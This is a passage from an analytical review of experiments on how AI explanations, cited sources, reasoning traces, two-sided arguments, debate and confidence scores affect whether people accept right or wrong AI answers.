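Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. A reader could notice this contradiction without already knowing either population, because 213 million is only about half of 430 million.

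When the model's answer was wrong, people were right 30.3% of the time if the explanation contradicted itself and 16.7% if it did not (p = 0.002). When a wrong answer had no explanation, they were right about 27% of the time. The contradictions therefore seem mainly to have cancelled the explanation's persuasive effect, and there is only weak evidence that a contradictory explanation is better than none.

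Kim and colleagues used contradictions that ChatGPT happened to produce, so people may have found the three answers with contradictory explanations easier to doubt for other reasons. A better test would compare the same explanation with and without the contradictory sentence. None of the explanations for right answers contradicted themselves, so the experiment also cannot show whether a contradiction would make people reject a right answer.

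Readers who knew nothing about the subject could use these contradictions despite Chen, Feng and colleagues' theorem. The theorem assumes that a model's answer already makes the best use of the information inside the model, but here the explanation contained figures that supported the other answer. To use those figures, readers needed only arithmetic, which the theory counts as a general ability. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to defend a wrong answer, which may have made contradictions more likely, but they found that its responses were similar when they only asked the question.

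### Links that people don't open

When participants had links, they opened at least one only about 26% of the time, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but did not open them and 19.5% for those without links. More careful participants may have been more likely to open links, which could explain some of this difference.

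Nearly two-thirds of those who opened a link still gave the wrong answer, perhaps partly because a link leads to a whole page rather than to the relevant sentence. Two of the three links for the Brazil question led to pages about Brazil alone, so a reader who opened one of those might have found only half of the comparison. People who opened links also spent about twice as long on a question (2.11 minutes compared with 1.08). In terms of the maze studies, links make checking possible but not always easy.

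Citations can also increase people's trust in an answer when they don't open the links. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions. The answers came with no citations, relevant citations or random citations taken from other people's questions. Even random citations increased trust, though less than relevant ones did. People checked the citations for only 9.77% of answers, even though hovering over a citation number to see the web address counted as a check. If people act on that trust, a developer could get them to agree with an answer by attaching unrelated links.

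People open sources even less often in ordinary use. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people clicked a cited source in 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, the AI-written summary Google shows with some search results. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found higher rates in its user study, but the highest, for ChatGPT, were only about 22% for hovering over references and 12% for clicking on them.

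Users describe their habits more favourably. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American AI users, most of whom reported checking answers at least some of the time, mainly by searching elsewhere or looking at sources. These reports can be consistent with the less favourable evidence, because someone may check only the few answers that matter to them.

Chatbot answers may often provide no source for the reader to open. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined hundreds of thousands of real chatbot exchanges. Of the answers that made a checkable claim or recommendation, 31.9% used wording that appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a written web address. The saved conversations may have lost some links that users saw. Still, a phrase like "experts recommend" makes an answer sound authoritative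 without giving the reader a source to check.

### Evidence beside the answer

People looked at evidence far more often when they could read it without leaving the page. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to consider eight factual claims, each with an AI's verdict of true or false and its certainty as a percentage. Participants could click to see two short passages of evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* analyses the same experiment for the effects of familiarity with a claim.

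The researchers randomly divided participants into three groups. One saw an explanation of the verdict, based on the evidence. Another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, covering where the passages agreed or conflicted with the claim and how this affected the AI's certainty. The third saw only a sentence repeating the verdict and the percentage. Participants then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

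Overall, 64% of participants opened both passages for every claim, and only three people opened none. The share who opened every passage was 83% in the group without a real explanation, 55% among those who saw explanations of uncertainty, and 57% among those who saw explanations of the verdict. Some people apparently relied on the explanation instead of checking the evidence.

| What participants saw | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used |
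|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Explanation of uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |
| Verdict and percentage only | 72.8% | 35.5% |

Participants relied on the AI's correct verdicts about twice as often as its incorrect ones, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. Warren and colleagues suggest that access to the evidence made up for differences between the explanations. They also argue that explanations that quote the evidence may make misleading reasoning easier to spot. Some participants described catching the AI's mistakes by comparing its explanation with the evidence.

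However, every participant had access to the evidence, so the experiment cannot show how much the evidence helped. The AI was wrong about only four claims, and people may have doubted some of those errors anyway, such as its verdict that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics. Declining a verdict was also easy, since participants could choose more research without having to say whether the claim was true.

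People who trusted the AI less used the evidence more (r = −0.29), while those who trusted it more relied more on the explanations (r = 0.26). Both correlations are weak. Distrust may lead people to check, rather than checking leading to distrust, and one participant said they checked the AI's claims because they didn't trust it. If that is typical, users who trust the AI most are the least likely to check its claims, though they most need to.

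*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* also reports that people used the AI's verdict 50% of the time when they reported relying on evidence and 64% when they did not. Because this comparison does not separate right verdicts from wrong ones, the lower rate could reflect general suspicion of the AI or better judgement.

By contrast, Kim and colleagues' participants opened links in 26% of cases. The difference fits the idea that people check when checking is easy, but the comparison is rough because the tasks differed and the fact-checking instructions drew attention to the evidence.

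### Sources that support a wrong answer

The links in Theta's responses led to mostly accurate pages, so the pages tended to contradict its wrong answers. But real sources can also seem to confirm an error. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology doctors answer 16 questions each, first alone and then again after seeing an AI's answer with its sources and judging whether each source supported that answer. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

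| | At least one source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to support the AI |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR (accepted a good correction) | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
| RSR (kept their own right answer) | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

When the AI was wrong, doctors who thought a source supported its answer usually gave up their own correct one. The numbers are small, and doctors already inclined to accept an answer may have been more willing to judge that a source supported it.

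The doctors had good reason to be guided by the sources. When most of the doctors who rated a question saw support for the AI's answer, the answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. Sources help users tell right answers from wrong ones only to the extent that they support right answers more often, and even specialists can be misled when sources support a wrong answer or fail to support a right one.

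### Whether a source counts as an explanation

Few of Kim and colleagues' participants knew the answers beforehand, but links helped them anyway, which is evidence that users don't need expertise to benefit. The links cannot have been a faithful account of how Theta reached its answers, because the researchers chose the answers first and a different AI system found the links. Even so, participants who saw links followed fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. The benefit was modest, since 68% still accepted a wrong answer that came with links alone.

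A defender of the three-part claim can reply that a link is evidence, not an explanation. This reply has some merit, because a link does not state why an answer is right, and links and explanations had different effects in the experiment. Kim and colleagues treat the two separately but accept that a source could be considered part of an explanation. One of their think-aloud participants saw it that way because a citation implies where the information came from. The citation would then be a faithful explanation if the model had used the source, but users cannot easily tell whether it did.

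The reply excludes too much. A highlighted path through a maze is also evidence that an exit is correct, and it too can help users without reflecting anything the AI did. The true labels of similar cases are evidence from outside the model. If none of these count as explanations, the claim loses much of the best evidence that task fit matters. It then applies mainly to accounts of the model's reasons, where users more plausibly need expertise and faithful explanations because they have no other way to judge the answer.

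The reply also doesn't cover contradictions, which are part of the explanation itself. Readers could use them without expertise and without knowing whether the text described the model's reasoning. But they are a weaker counterexample than links, because people did only slightly better with a contradictory explanation than with none.

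## Language model answers that users cannot check: exam problems

A student who doubts a chatbot's solution to a hard calculus problem may have no source to check and only the model's reasons to go on. Vardhan Palod, Upasana Biswas and Subbarao Kambhampati deliberately put participants in this situation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They argue that people who can check an answer themselves may ignore the explanation, so testing them would reveal little about its effect.

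The participants were high school graduates who had studied mathematics, physics and chemistry, but not to the level of the problems, which came from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. One problem asked for the integral of *x*² cos *x* / (1 + *eˣ*) from −π/2 to π/2, which is π²/4 − 2.

Each person judged whether eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 were correct, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Four of the eight answers were wrong. The researchers wanted many errors because people who accept everything from a nearly perfect model look like good judges. They assigned 25 people to each of five groups:

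- One group saw only the answer.
- One also saw R1's full reasoning trace.
- One saw a summary of the trace by another model.
- One saw a one-sided argument, in which another model explained why the answer was correct.
- One saw a two-sided argument, in which that model gave reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might not.

### False trust

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. If someone accepts five answers and two of them are wrong, their false trust is 40%. Half of the answers in the experiment were wrong, so people who accepted answers at random would average about 50%.

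The gap in the table is the percentage of right answers that people accepted minus the percentage of wrong answers they accepted. It is zero for people who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap, in points | False trust | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% | 53.8% |
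| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| One-sided argument | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Two-sided argument | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% | 60.4% |

The researchers conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They also write that traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone. Their figures do not support this, because the answer-only group had the highest false trust.

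The trace widened the gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers as much as the two-sided argument did. The two-sided, summary and trace groups all accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the answer-only group, although the trace group did so by a tiny margin. The researchers describe only the two-sided group as having done so. Only the one-sided argument made people accept more wrong answers, and it increased their acceptance of right answers by more.

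In a footnote, Palod and colleagues suggest that the answer-only group had high false trust because its members knew too little to judge a bare answer. This is plausible, but it implies that the explanations gave the other groups some useful information.

### How much the differences could be due to chance

The published percentages imply that the answer-only group accepted 110 answers, 52 of them wrong. The two-sided group also accepted 110, of which 45 were wrong. The difference in false trust is 6.4 percentage points, and its standard error is roughly

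√(0.473 × 0.527 / 110 + 0.409 × 0.591 / 110) ≈ 0.067.

This gives a 95% interval of about 6.4 ± 13.1 points, so two-sided arguments could have done anything from lowering false trust by 19.5 points to raising it by 6.7. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the calculation treats all the judgements as independent, although each person made eight of them and four of the problems were the same for everyone. The trace and the two-sided argument differ by only one point, which is too little to justify preferring either.

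The same method gives a clearer result for right answers, which people accepted 14.6 points more often with the trace (±13.0). Their acceptance of wrong answers barely changed, but the margin of error there is about 14 points. The experiment was therefore too small to tell whether the trace helped people recognise right answers or made them more willing to accept any answer.

### People who could and could not solve the problem

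Before seeing the AI's answer, participants said whether they knew the answer immediately, might solve the problem with more time, or could not solve it. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements at each level of familiarity.

| What participants saw | Knew the answer | Might solve it | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
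| One-sided argument | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Two-sided argument | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who said they knew the answer did best when they saw only the AI's answer. They had already written down their own, so they could compare the two. But the percentages in this column appear to come from only about 35 judgements in the answer-only group and between 11 and 24 in each of the others. One more correct judgement in the trace group would have raised its score by nine points. These samples are too small to show that explanations harm people who know the subject.

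People who could not solve the problem did better with every type of explanation than with the answer alone, which counts against the idea that explanations help only experts. The evidence is only suggestive, because the trace's 12-point advantage would have a margin of error of about 14 points even with 100 judgements from these people in each group. The answer-only group also did slightly worse than chance (50%), so the explanations look more helpful than they would if compared with chance.

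A person who would never think of the right method for a problem may still know enough to follow the algebra once someone else has written it down. Palod and colleagues recruited people with a basic scientific education because they expected others to find every explanation equally opaque. The result therefore fits Chen, Feng and colleagues' theory, in which users need some relevant knowledge but not enough to find the answer themselves.

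### What a reader can check in a trace

R1's trace for the integral shows why a reasoning trace can be useful even if it is unfaithful. The trace removes the exponential by using the fact that *x*² cos *x* has the same value at *x* and −*x*, then works out the remaining integral of *x*² cos *x* from 0 to π/2 step by step. If R1 had remembered the answer from its training data, the trace would misrepresent how R1 got it, but anyone who knows calculus could still use the derivation to confirm the answer, much as people could check a highlighted path through a maze.

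A user may also be unable to check the reasoning in a faithful trace. Suppose a model chooses a formula because the problem resembles one it has seen before, and its trace accurately shows this. A user who doesn't know when the formula applies can see why the model chose it but can't tell whether the choice was right.

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested how the format of a reasoning trace affects people's ability to find mistakes. The 50 participants read GPT-5's reasoning about school arithmetic, factual questions and logic puzzles in six formats. The researchers had planted one error in some of the traces.

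Participants located 95.5% of the errors in plain step-by-step traces and wrongly reported an error in 7.7% of the sound ones. When the trace set out a plan first, they located 57.1% of the errors and wrongly reported one in 19.2% of sound traces. Yet slightly more people preferred the format with a plan. Each percentage comes from at most a few dozen judgements, and participants could probably have solved many of these problems themselves. Exam candidates reading a solution beyond their level would presumably find fewer mistakes.

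Missing steps are particularly hard to notice because, unlike a contradiction, they can be spotted only by a reader who knows what should be there. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read one trace in which a model judged whether someone's behaviour was morally acceptable. Participants reported an error in 69.0% of traces with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of sound traces.

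Confident wording made people less likely to report errors. Their trust in the model also correlated strongly with whether they agreed with its verdict (r = 0.82). The questions were moral ones, on which people have their own opinions, so they may judge a physics solution differently.

In the exam experiment, people had a poor sense of which explanations came from the model's own work. After judging each answer, they said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached that answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments, which a different model had written afterwards, but for only 56.5% of the traces.

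The published figures also imply that when people found a trace helpful, they accepted about 89% of right answers and 84% of wrong ones. When they didn't find it helpful, they accepted about 53% of right answers and 22% of wrong ones. Finding a trace helpful may make people less critical of the answer. But people rated the trace after deciding whether to accept the answer, so some may have called it helpful because they had already accepted the answer.

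### Arguments for and against an answer

The answer to the integral was correct, and the two-sided argument contained no real objection to it. The case against the answer only listed mistakes that someone might make, such as misusing the symmetry or getting −1 instead of 1 in one step. A careful reader could notice that the AI had found nothing wrong. If models generally make weaker cases against right answers than against wrong ones, comparing the two sides can help people judge the answer.

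*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found some support for this. Crowd workers, 16 in each condition, judged whether claims were true. One group saw ChatGPT's verdict and its reasons, another saw ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim without a verdict, and a third read passages from Wikipedia.

| What participants saw | Accuracy on claims where ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy on claims where its verdict was wrong |
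|---|---|---|
| Verdict and reasons | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments on both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |

People who saw arguments for both sides most often commented that they had chosen the stronger one. In about a quarter of cases, they noticed that both arguments supported the same answer, even though ChatGPT was told to argue opposite sides. But ChatGPT could also invent evidence for a false claim. For example, its argument for the claim that a baseball manager ranked third in career wins repeated that ranking, although he ranked fifth.

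Arguments on both sides reduced overreliance but made people less accurate when the AI was right. If *a* is the share of cases in which the AI is right, replacing the one-sided explanation with both sides changes accuracy by

0.21(1 − *a*) − 0.14*a*.

This is positive only when *a* is below 0.60. The same calculation for one-sided and two-sided arguments in the exam experiment gives a threshold of about 0.64. Palod and colleagues set their AI's accuracy at 50%, which favoured two-sided arguments. If people accepted answers at the same rates from a model that was right 90% of the time, they would judge about 71% of answers correctly with one-sided arguments and 66% with two-sided ones, though they would still catch more of the model's errors with two-sided arguments.

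Researchers have also tested a longer exchange called debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other and a person decides who is right. Debate is meant to help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about little-known technologies. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

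Part of the improvement after debate may have come from people giving up mistaken beliefs and guessing, since they started below the 50% expected from guessing. Guessing alone would not have raised their accuracy to 57.6%, although that figure is uncertain with only about 90 people. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that debate led to more accurate judgements of COVID-19 claims than a one-sided adviser did. In Carro and colleagues' design, the single adviser defended both true and false claims, so it was about as unreliable as the AI in the exam experiment. Debate would be less likely to outperform an adviser that was usually correct.

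### Matching the argument to the user's trust

An AI could show whichever side would counter the user's current bias, instead of always showing both. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested this with lay people answering school science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms. Each participant worked through 30 problems. For each problem, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, and answered again. After learning the right answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

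This trust rating predicted how people used the AI's next answer. In cases where doctors had first chosen a different diagnosis from the AI's, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. In these same cases, they rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

Srinivasan and Thomason then had the AI show an argument for its answer when a user's trust was 4 or below, and reasons to doubt it when trust was above 8. They tested each type separately, with 30 lay people or 20 doctors in each condition, and later tested the two together.

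Supporting arguments reduced underreliance by 13–31% at times of low trust, depending on the task and the AI. Counter-arguments reduced overreliance by 10–23% at times of high trust. Participants' final decisions at those times were also 10–19% more accurate with supporting arguments and 8–20% more accurate with counter-arguments.

These gains came at least partly from people getting better at telling right advice from wrong. The researchers added the rates of overreliance and underreliance, and the total fell in both experiments. It can fall only if the gap between how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice widens, so the gains were not just the result of pushing people towards the AI at some times and away from it at others.

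The AI in these experiments was a simulation that gave right or wrong answers at random, with set probabilities. GPT-4o wrote the arguments under instructions to defend or question a given answer, regardless of which answer it would have chosen itself. The arguments therefore could not have been faithful accounts of how the simulated AI reached its answers. This is further evidence that an explanation can help without being faithful.

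The researchers repeated the lay experiment with a real language model, Llama 3.1, and 30 people in each of two conditions. The model answered each question ten times and gave its most common answer. When trust was low, it showed its reasoning from an attempt that reached that answer. When trust was high, it showed its reasoning from an attempt that reached the other answer, if any attempt had done so.

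| | Without added arguments | Arguments matched to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Correct decisions when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

### Whether timing is a further condition

The same arguments helped less when the AI showed them with every answer. Constant supporting arguments made the doctors less accurate, and constant counter-arguments left lay people who trusted an overconfident AI worse off than no arguments did. The people and the type of argument were similar in both conditions, which suggests that an explanation's usefulness can depend on when the user sees it.

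But the experiments do not fully separate timing from other causes. People had to wait 15 seconds before deciding whenever a supporting argument appeared, and the extra time may have helped. In a separate test, making people wait ten seconds when their trust was high reduced overreliance. A message that the AI was "thinking" did not help when trust was low, but it appeared before the advice, so it gave people no extra time to consider the answer.

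Matching arguments to trust also meant showing fewer of them, which may have kept people from ignoring them. Srinivasan and Thomason could have tested this by showing another group the same number of arguments at random moments. If random timing worked equally well, the benefit would come from showing fewer arguments rather than from matching them to trust.

Comparing moments of low trust across groups is also risky because the arguments may change people's trust. The people who reach a rating of 4 after seeing supporting arguments may differ from those who reach it without them. And a few distrustful participants can account for many of the low-trust cases. When the researchers averaged results by person instead, they saw similar trends, but most conditions had fewer than ten people with enough low-trust or high-trust cases to include.

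If the effect of timing is real, it could count as part of task fit rather than as a fourth condition, because a user who trusts an AI too much needs a reason to doubt it. An explanation's fit could then change within minutes, even if the user and the task stay the same. This account of fit is not circular, because Srinivasan and Thomason chose their trust thresholds from an earlier experiment, before testing the arguments.

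High trust can be justified, however, because the AI may be much more accurate than the user. A better rule would compare the user's trust with the AI's reliability on the task, as Srinivasan and Thomason suggest for future work.

Outside an experiment, an AI would also need to estimate how much its user trusts it. The researchers tried to do this from the AI's recent accuracy, its confidence and how often the user had been right. Their best estimate correlated only moderately with users' own ratings of their trust (r = 0.51), and none of their methods reliably detected when trust was very low or high. The estimates also required knowing which answers were right, and a system would rarely have this information straight after each decision.

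## Explanations compared with a bare prediction or a confidence score

A system can show a confidence score with its prediction even if it cannot measure how much the user trusts it. Most classifiers produce such a score with every prediction, and a user can read "63%" in a second. An explanation takes longer to read, so a developer who adds one needs evidence that it leads to better decisions than the prediction alone or the prediction with a confidence score.

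Many experiments compare people who see AI predictions with explanations to people who have no AI, so any improvement could come entirely from the predictions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) lists eight earlier studies in which people did better with explained predictions than alone, but in all eight the AI did better still by itself. In one of them, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with explained predictions, while the AI was right 87.0% of the time. Participants would have scored about 12 percentage points higher on average if they had accepted every prediction.

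### Reviews and law-school questions

Bansal and colleagues wanted tasks on which blindly following the AI was not the best strategy. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers and, after screening, had about 100 in each condition. Some judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, some did the same for 50 book reviews, and others answered 20 logic questions from the law school admission test. They picked items on which the AI was about as accurate as people (84% for reviews and 65% for logic questions). They also paid a bonus for scoring above 90% on the reviews, which nobody could earn by copying the AI. Participants learned the right answer after each item.

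Everyone who had AI help saw the AI's prediction and confidence. Some also saw an explanation of the predicted answer, which was highlighted words for reviews and a one- or two-sentence argument for logic questions. Others saw explanations of the two most likely answers. A third, "adaptive" version explained only the predicted answer when the AI's confidence was high and both answers when it was lower. One of the researchers wrote the arguments for the logic questions using a test-preparation book, because no program could produce reasonable ones at the time.

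The table gives average accuracy, using figures that Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) compiled for *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*.

| | Beer reviews | Book reviews | Logic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 84% | 84% | 65% |
| People alone | 82% | 87.5% | 58% |
| Prediction and confidence | 89% | 90.5% | 69.5% |
| The same, with the predicted answer explained | 88% | 92% | 68.5% |
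| The same, with two answers explained | 87.5% | 91% | 68% |
| The same, with adaptive explanations | 88% | 92% | 70% |

Every group with AI help was more accurate than either people or the AI alone. Explanations changed accuracy by at most 1.5 points in either direction, and none of these differences was statistically significant. When one of the researchers chose the highlights for the reviews by hand, accuracy was about the same as with the AI's highlights, although participants preferred the hand-picked ones.

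The small overall differences combine larger effects in opposite directions. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the predicted answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which is the usual pattern when explanations persuade people to accept the AI's answer. Adaptive explanations made people agree with the AI less often when its confidence was low, as intended, but not enough to raise overall accuracy significantly.

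### What a confidence score can do

The confidence score in Bansal and colleagues' study may have been so hard to improve on because users could use it to decide when to rely on the AI. To decide when to show adaptive explanations, the researchers split each set of 50 reviews at the AI's median confidence, about 89%. The AI made one error in the more confident half and seven in the other. A user could therefore accept the AI's answers on the 25 confident cases and judge the rest alone. Someone who was right on 82% of the remaining beer reviews would get 24 + 20.5 = 44.5 of the 50 right, or 89%, the same accuracy that people with the confidence score achieved.

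The participants may not have used this rule, and reviews that are hard for an AI may also be harder for people. But users can tell from the confidence score roughly where the errors are, which they often can't do from highlighted words. The score also complements users' own judgement, because these participants could read the doubtful reviews themselves.

A confidence score is useful only if it is reasonably well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. Neural networks are often overconfident, according to earlier research summarized in *AI, Take the Wheel*, and Bansal and colleagues had to correct their classifier's scores before showing them. Even a well-calibrated score doesn't reveal the occasional error the AI makes with high confidence.

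It is less clear that a confidence score improves on a bare prediction. Bansal and colleagues could not test this, because none of their participants saw a prediction without one. Schemmer and colleagues include an experiment on identifying dog breeds, with about 150 people in each group, in which people were right 80.1% of the time with the AI's confidence and 79.9% without it. However, *AI, Take the Wheel* cites a medical study in which confidence scores improved diagnosis. So when people do equally well with explanations and with confidence scores, both may have helped, or neither.

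People do pay attention to a confidence score. In the fact-checking experiment that *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* analyses, every participant saw the AI's certainty as a percentage. On a seven-point scale, their confidence in their own decisions averaged about 5.9 when the AI was very certain and 5.6 when it was not. Their confidence and how much they said they relied on the AI did not differ detectably whether they also saw an explanation of the verdict, an explanation of the uncertainty or neither.

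### Visual puzzles and verbal ones

In a more recent set of experiments, explanations clearly beat the alternatives on one task. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested university students in science and engineering on two kinds of reasoning. In the visual task, students saw a grid of shapes with one panel missing and chose which of eight options completed the pattern. The verbal task used logic questions from the law school admission test, as in Bansal and colleagues' experiment.

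Both tasks had 20 people in each condition and ten items per person, chosen so that the AI was right on six. Some participants saw only the AI's answer. Others also saw an explanation, or the probability the AI assigned to each option. The researchers recorded how often people accepted the AI's right answers and how often they recovered from its wrong ones by choosing the right answer themselves. Recovery is harder than rejecting the AI's answer when there are several other options.

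On the visual puzzles, people without AI scored 24.6%, and the groups with AI scored between 53.5% and 60.5%. No two groups with AI differed significantly. People who read explanations by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from its errors in 13 of 80 decisions (16.2%), compared with 30 of 80 (37.5%) for people who saw probabilities. Despite this gap, recovery did not differ significantly across the four conditions (*p* = .055).

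The comparison is also weak because the probabilities came from a specialised puzzle-solving network, not from Claude. The two groups were therefore correcting different models' mistakes, and one model's mistakes may have been easier to see. The probabilities also covered all eight options, so a participant who doubted the AI's first choice could look at its second, which a single confidence score wouldn't show.

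Cohen and colleagues also calculated that accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5% if a program had accepted the AI's answer whenever the AI's first choice was well ahead of its second, and otherwise kept the participant's answer. They devised this rule after the experiment and applied it to the same participants' answers, so it may do less well elsewhere. But the gain suggests that participants did not make full use of the information they had.

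In a smaller experiment, 27 students saw the prediction first and then the explanation, so that the effect of each could be measured separately. Their accuracy on the visual puzzles rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the prediction and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence barely changed after the prediction, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after they read or saw the explanation. Someone who measured only confidence would therefore have wrongly attributed the improvement to the explanation.

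The results for the logic questions were very different.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Recovery from wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Prediction and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Prediction and a person's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Prediction and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

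With ChatGPT-5's explanations, people accepted more of the AI's right answers and recovered from more of its wrong ones, a combination that persuasion alone cannot produce. They were significantly more accurate than every other group and were the only group to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%. It is unknown whether they did better than they would have alone, because nobody answered the logic questions without AI.

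The improvement in recovery is less certain than the improvement in accuracy. The paper gives the same test statistic for both, which is probably a copying error. Recovery was 20 points higher with ChatGPT-5's explanations than with the prediction alone, with a margin of error of about 15 points if all the decisions are treated as independent. Each person also saw only four wrong answers, so a single explanation with an obvious flaw could have accounted for the whole difference.

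Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suited the logic questions better than the visual puzzles. Readers have to turn sentences about a visual puzzle back into shapes and positions, whereas a logic question is already made of sentences. Participants in the maze studies had the same difficulty with written directions. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks also differed in the AI used, the quality of the explanations and the usefulness of the probabilities. On the logic questions, ChatGPT-5 often assigned a very high probability to its wrong answers, so users got little warning of errors from the probabilities.

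The lack of benefit that Bansal and colleagues found on the same type of question is harder to explain. When Cohen and colleagues reused their human-written arguments, people did much worse with those than with ChatGPT-5's. Bansal and colleagues had limited each argument to two sentences and written one for every option, including the wrong ones. Such arguments may be too short to check, and those for wrong options may be too carefully written for people to notice the errors. If so, ChatGPT-5's arguments helped in the later experiment because their reasoning was detailed enough to inspect, but neither team measured how easily people could verify an answer.

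### Written accounts of a prediction

Language models can also turn a statistical prediction into a fluent paragraph, and two papers from May 2026 tested whether this improves decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted either whether someone's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a class. They saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about 70% of the time, either alone or with a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. They learned the right answer after each decision.

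Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups (*p* = .44). People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none. Extremely persuasive explanations did not increase this further, perhaps because their exaggerated language put readers off. In an exploratory analysis, the explanations raised acceptance of wrong predictions at least as much as acceptance of right ones. Extremely persuasive explanations slowed people down, even though the timer started only after the whole text had appeared.

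Fok and Weld's theory would predict this failure. A student's profile does not contain the final grade, so readers cannot use a paragraph about the profile to confirm that the student passed. The logic questions, by contrast, contained everything needed to work out the answer.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested written explanations of a program that forecast a household's weekly electricity use. The explanations came from a method that had scored highly for plausibility and clarity in earlier work, but they did not improve readers' accuracy on any of five tasks. In one task, readers estimated how far off a forecast was. Those who had the feature attributions and the program's track record were right 41.7% of the time, compared with 39.2% for those who also had the written explanation. When the program received abnormal inputs, the explanations made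 readers less likely to notice that its forecasts were unreliable.

However, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 stood in for human readers. Language models can respond very differently from people to the same text, as they did in Hong and Roth's experiment. The electricity study gives developers a reason to be wary of judging explanations by how well they read, but it provides no direct evidence about human decisions.

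In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people gained slightly from written explanations, although they rejected wrong advice about as often with explanations as without. The 240 participants judged whether used cars were reasonably priced. GPT-5.1 had assessed each car from its photographs, from its specifications and from both together. Some participants saw only the combined verdict, while others saw all three, and half of each group also saw explanations.

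Explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Showing the AI's separate photograph-based and specification-based assessments had a similar effect, but it also lowered rejection of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. Participants followed the AI more when they could see that the two assessments agreed, even though agreement did not make the AI more likely to be right. The researchers had chosen the cars so that it was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed.

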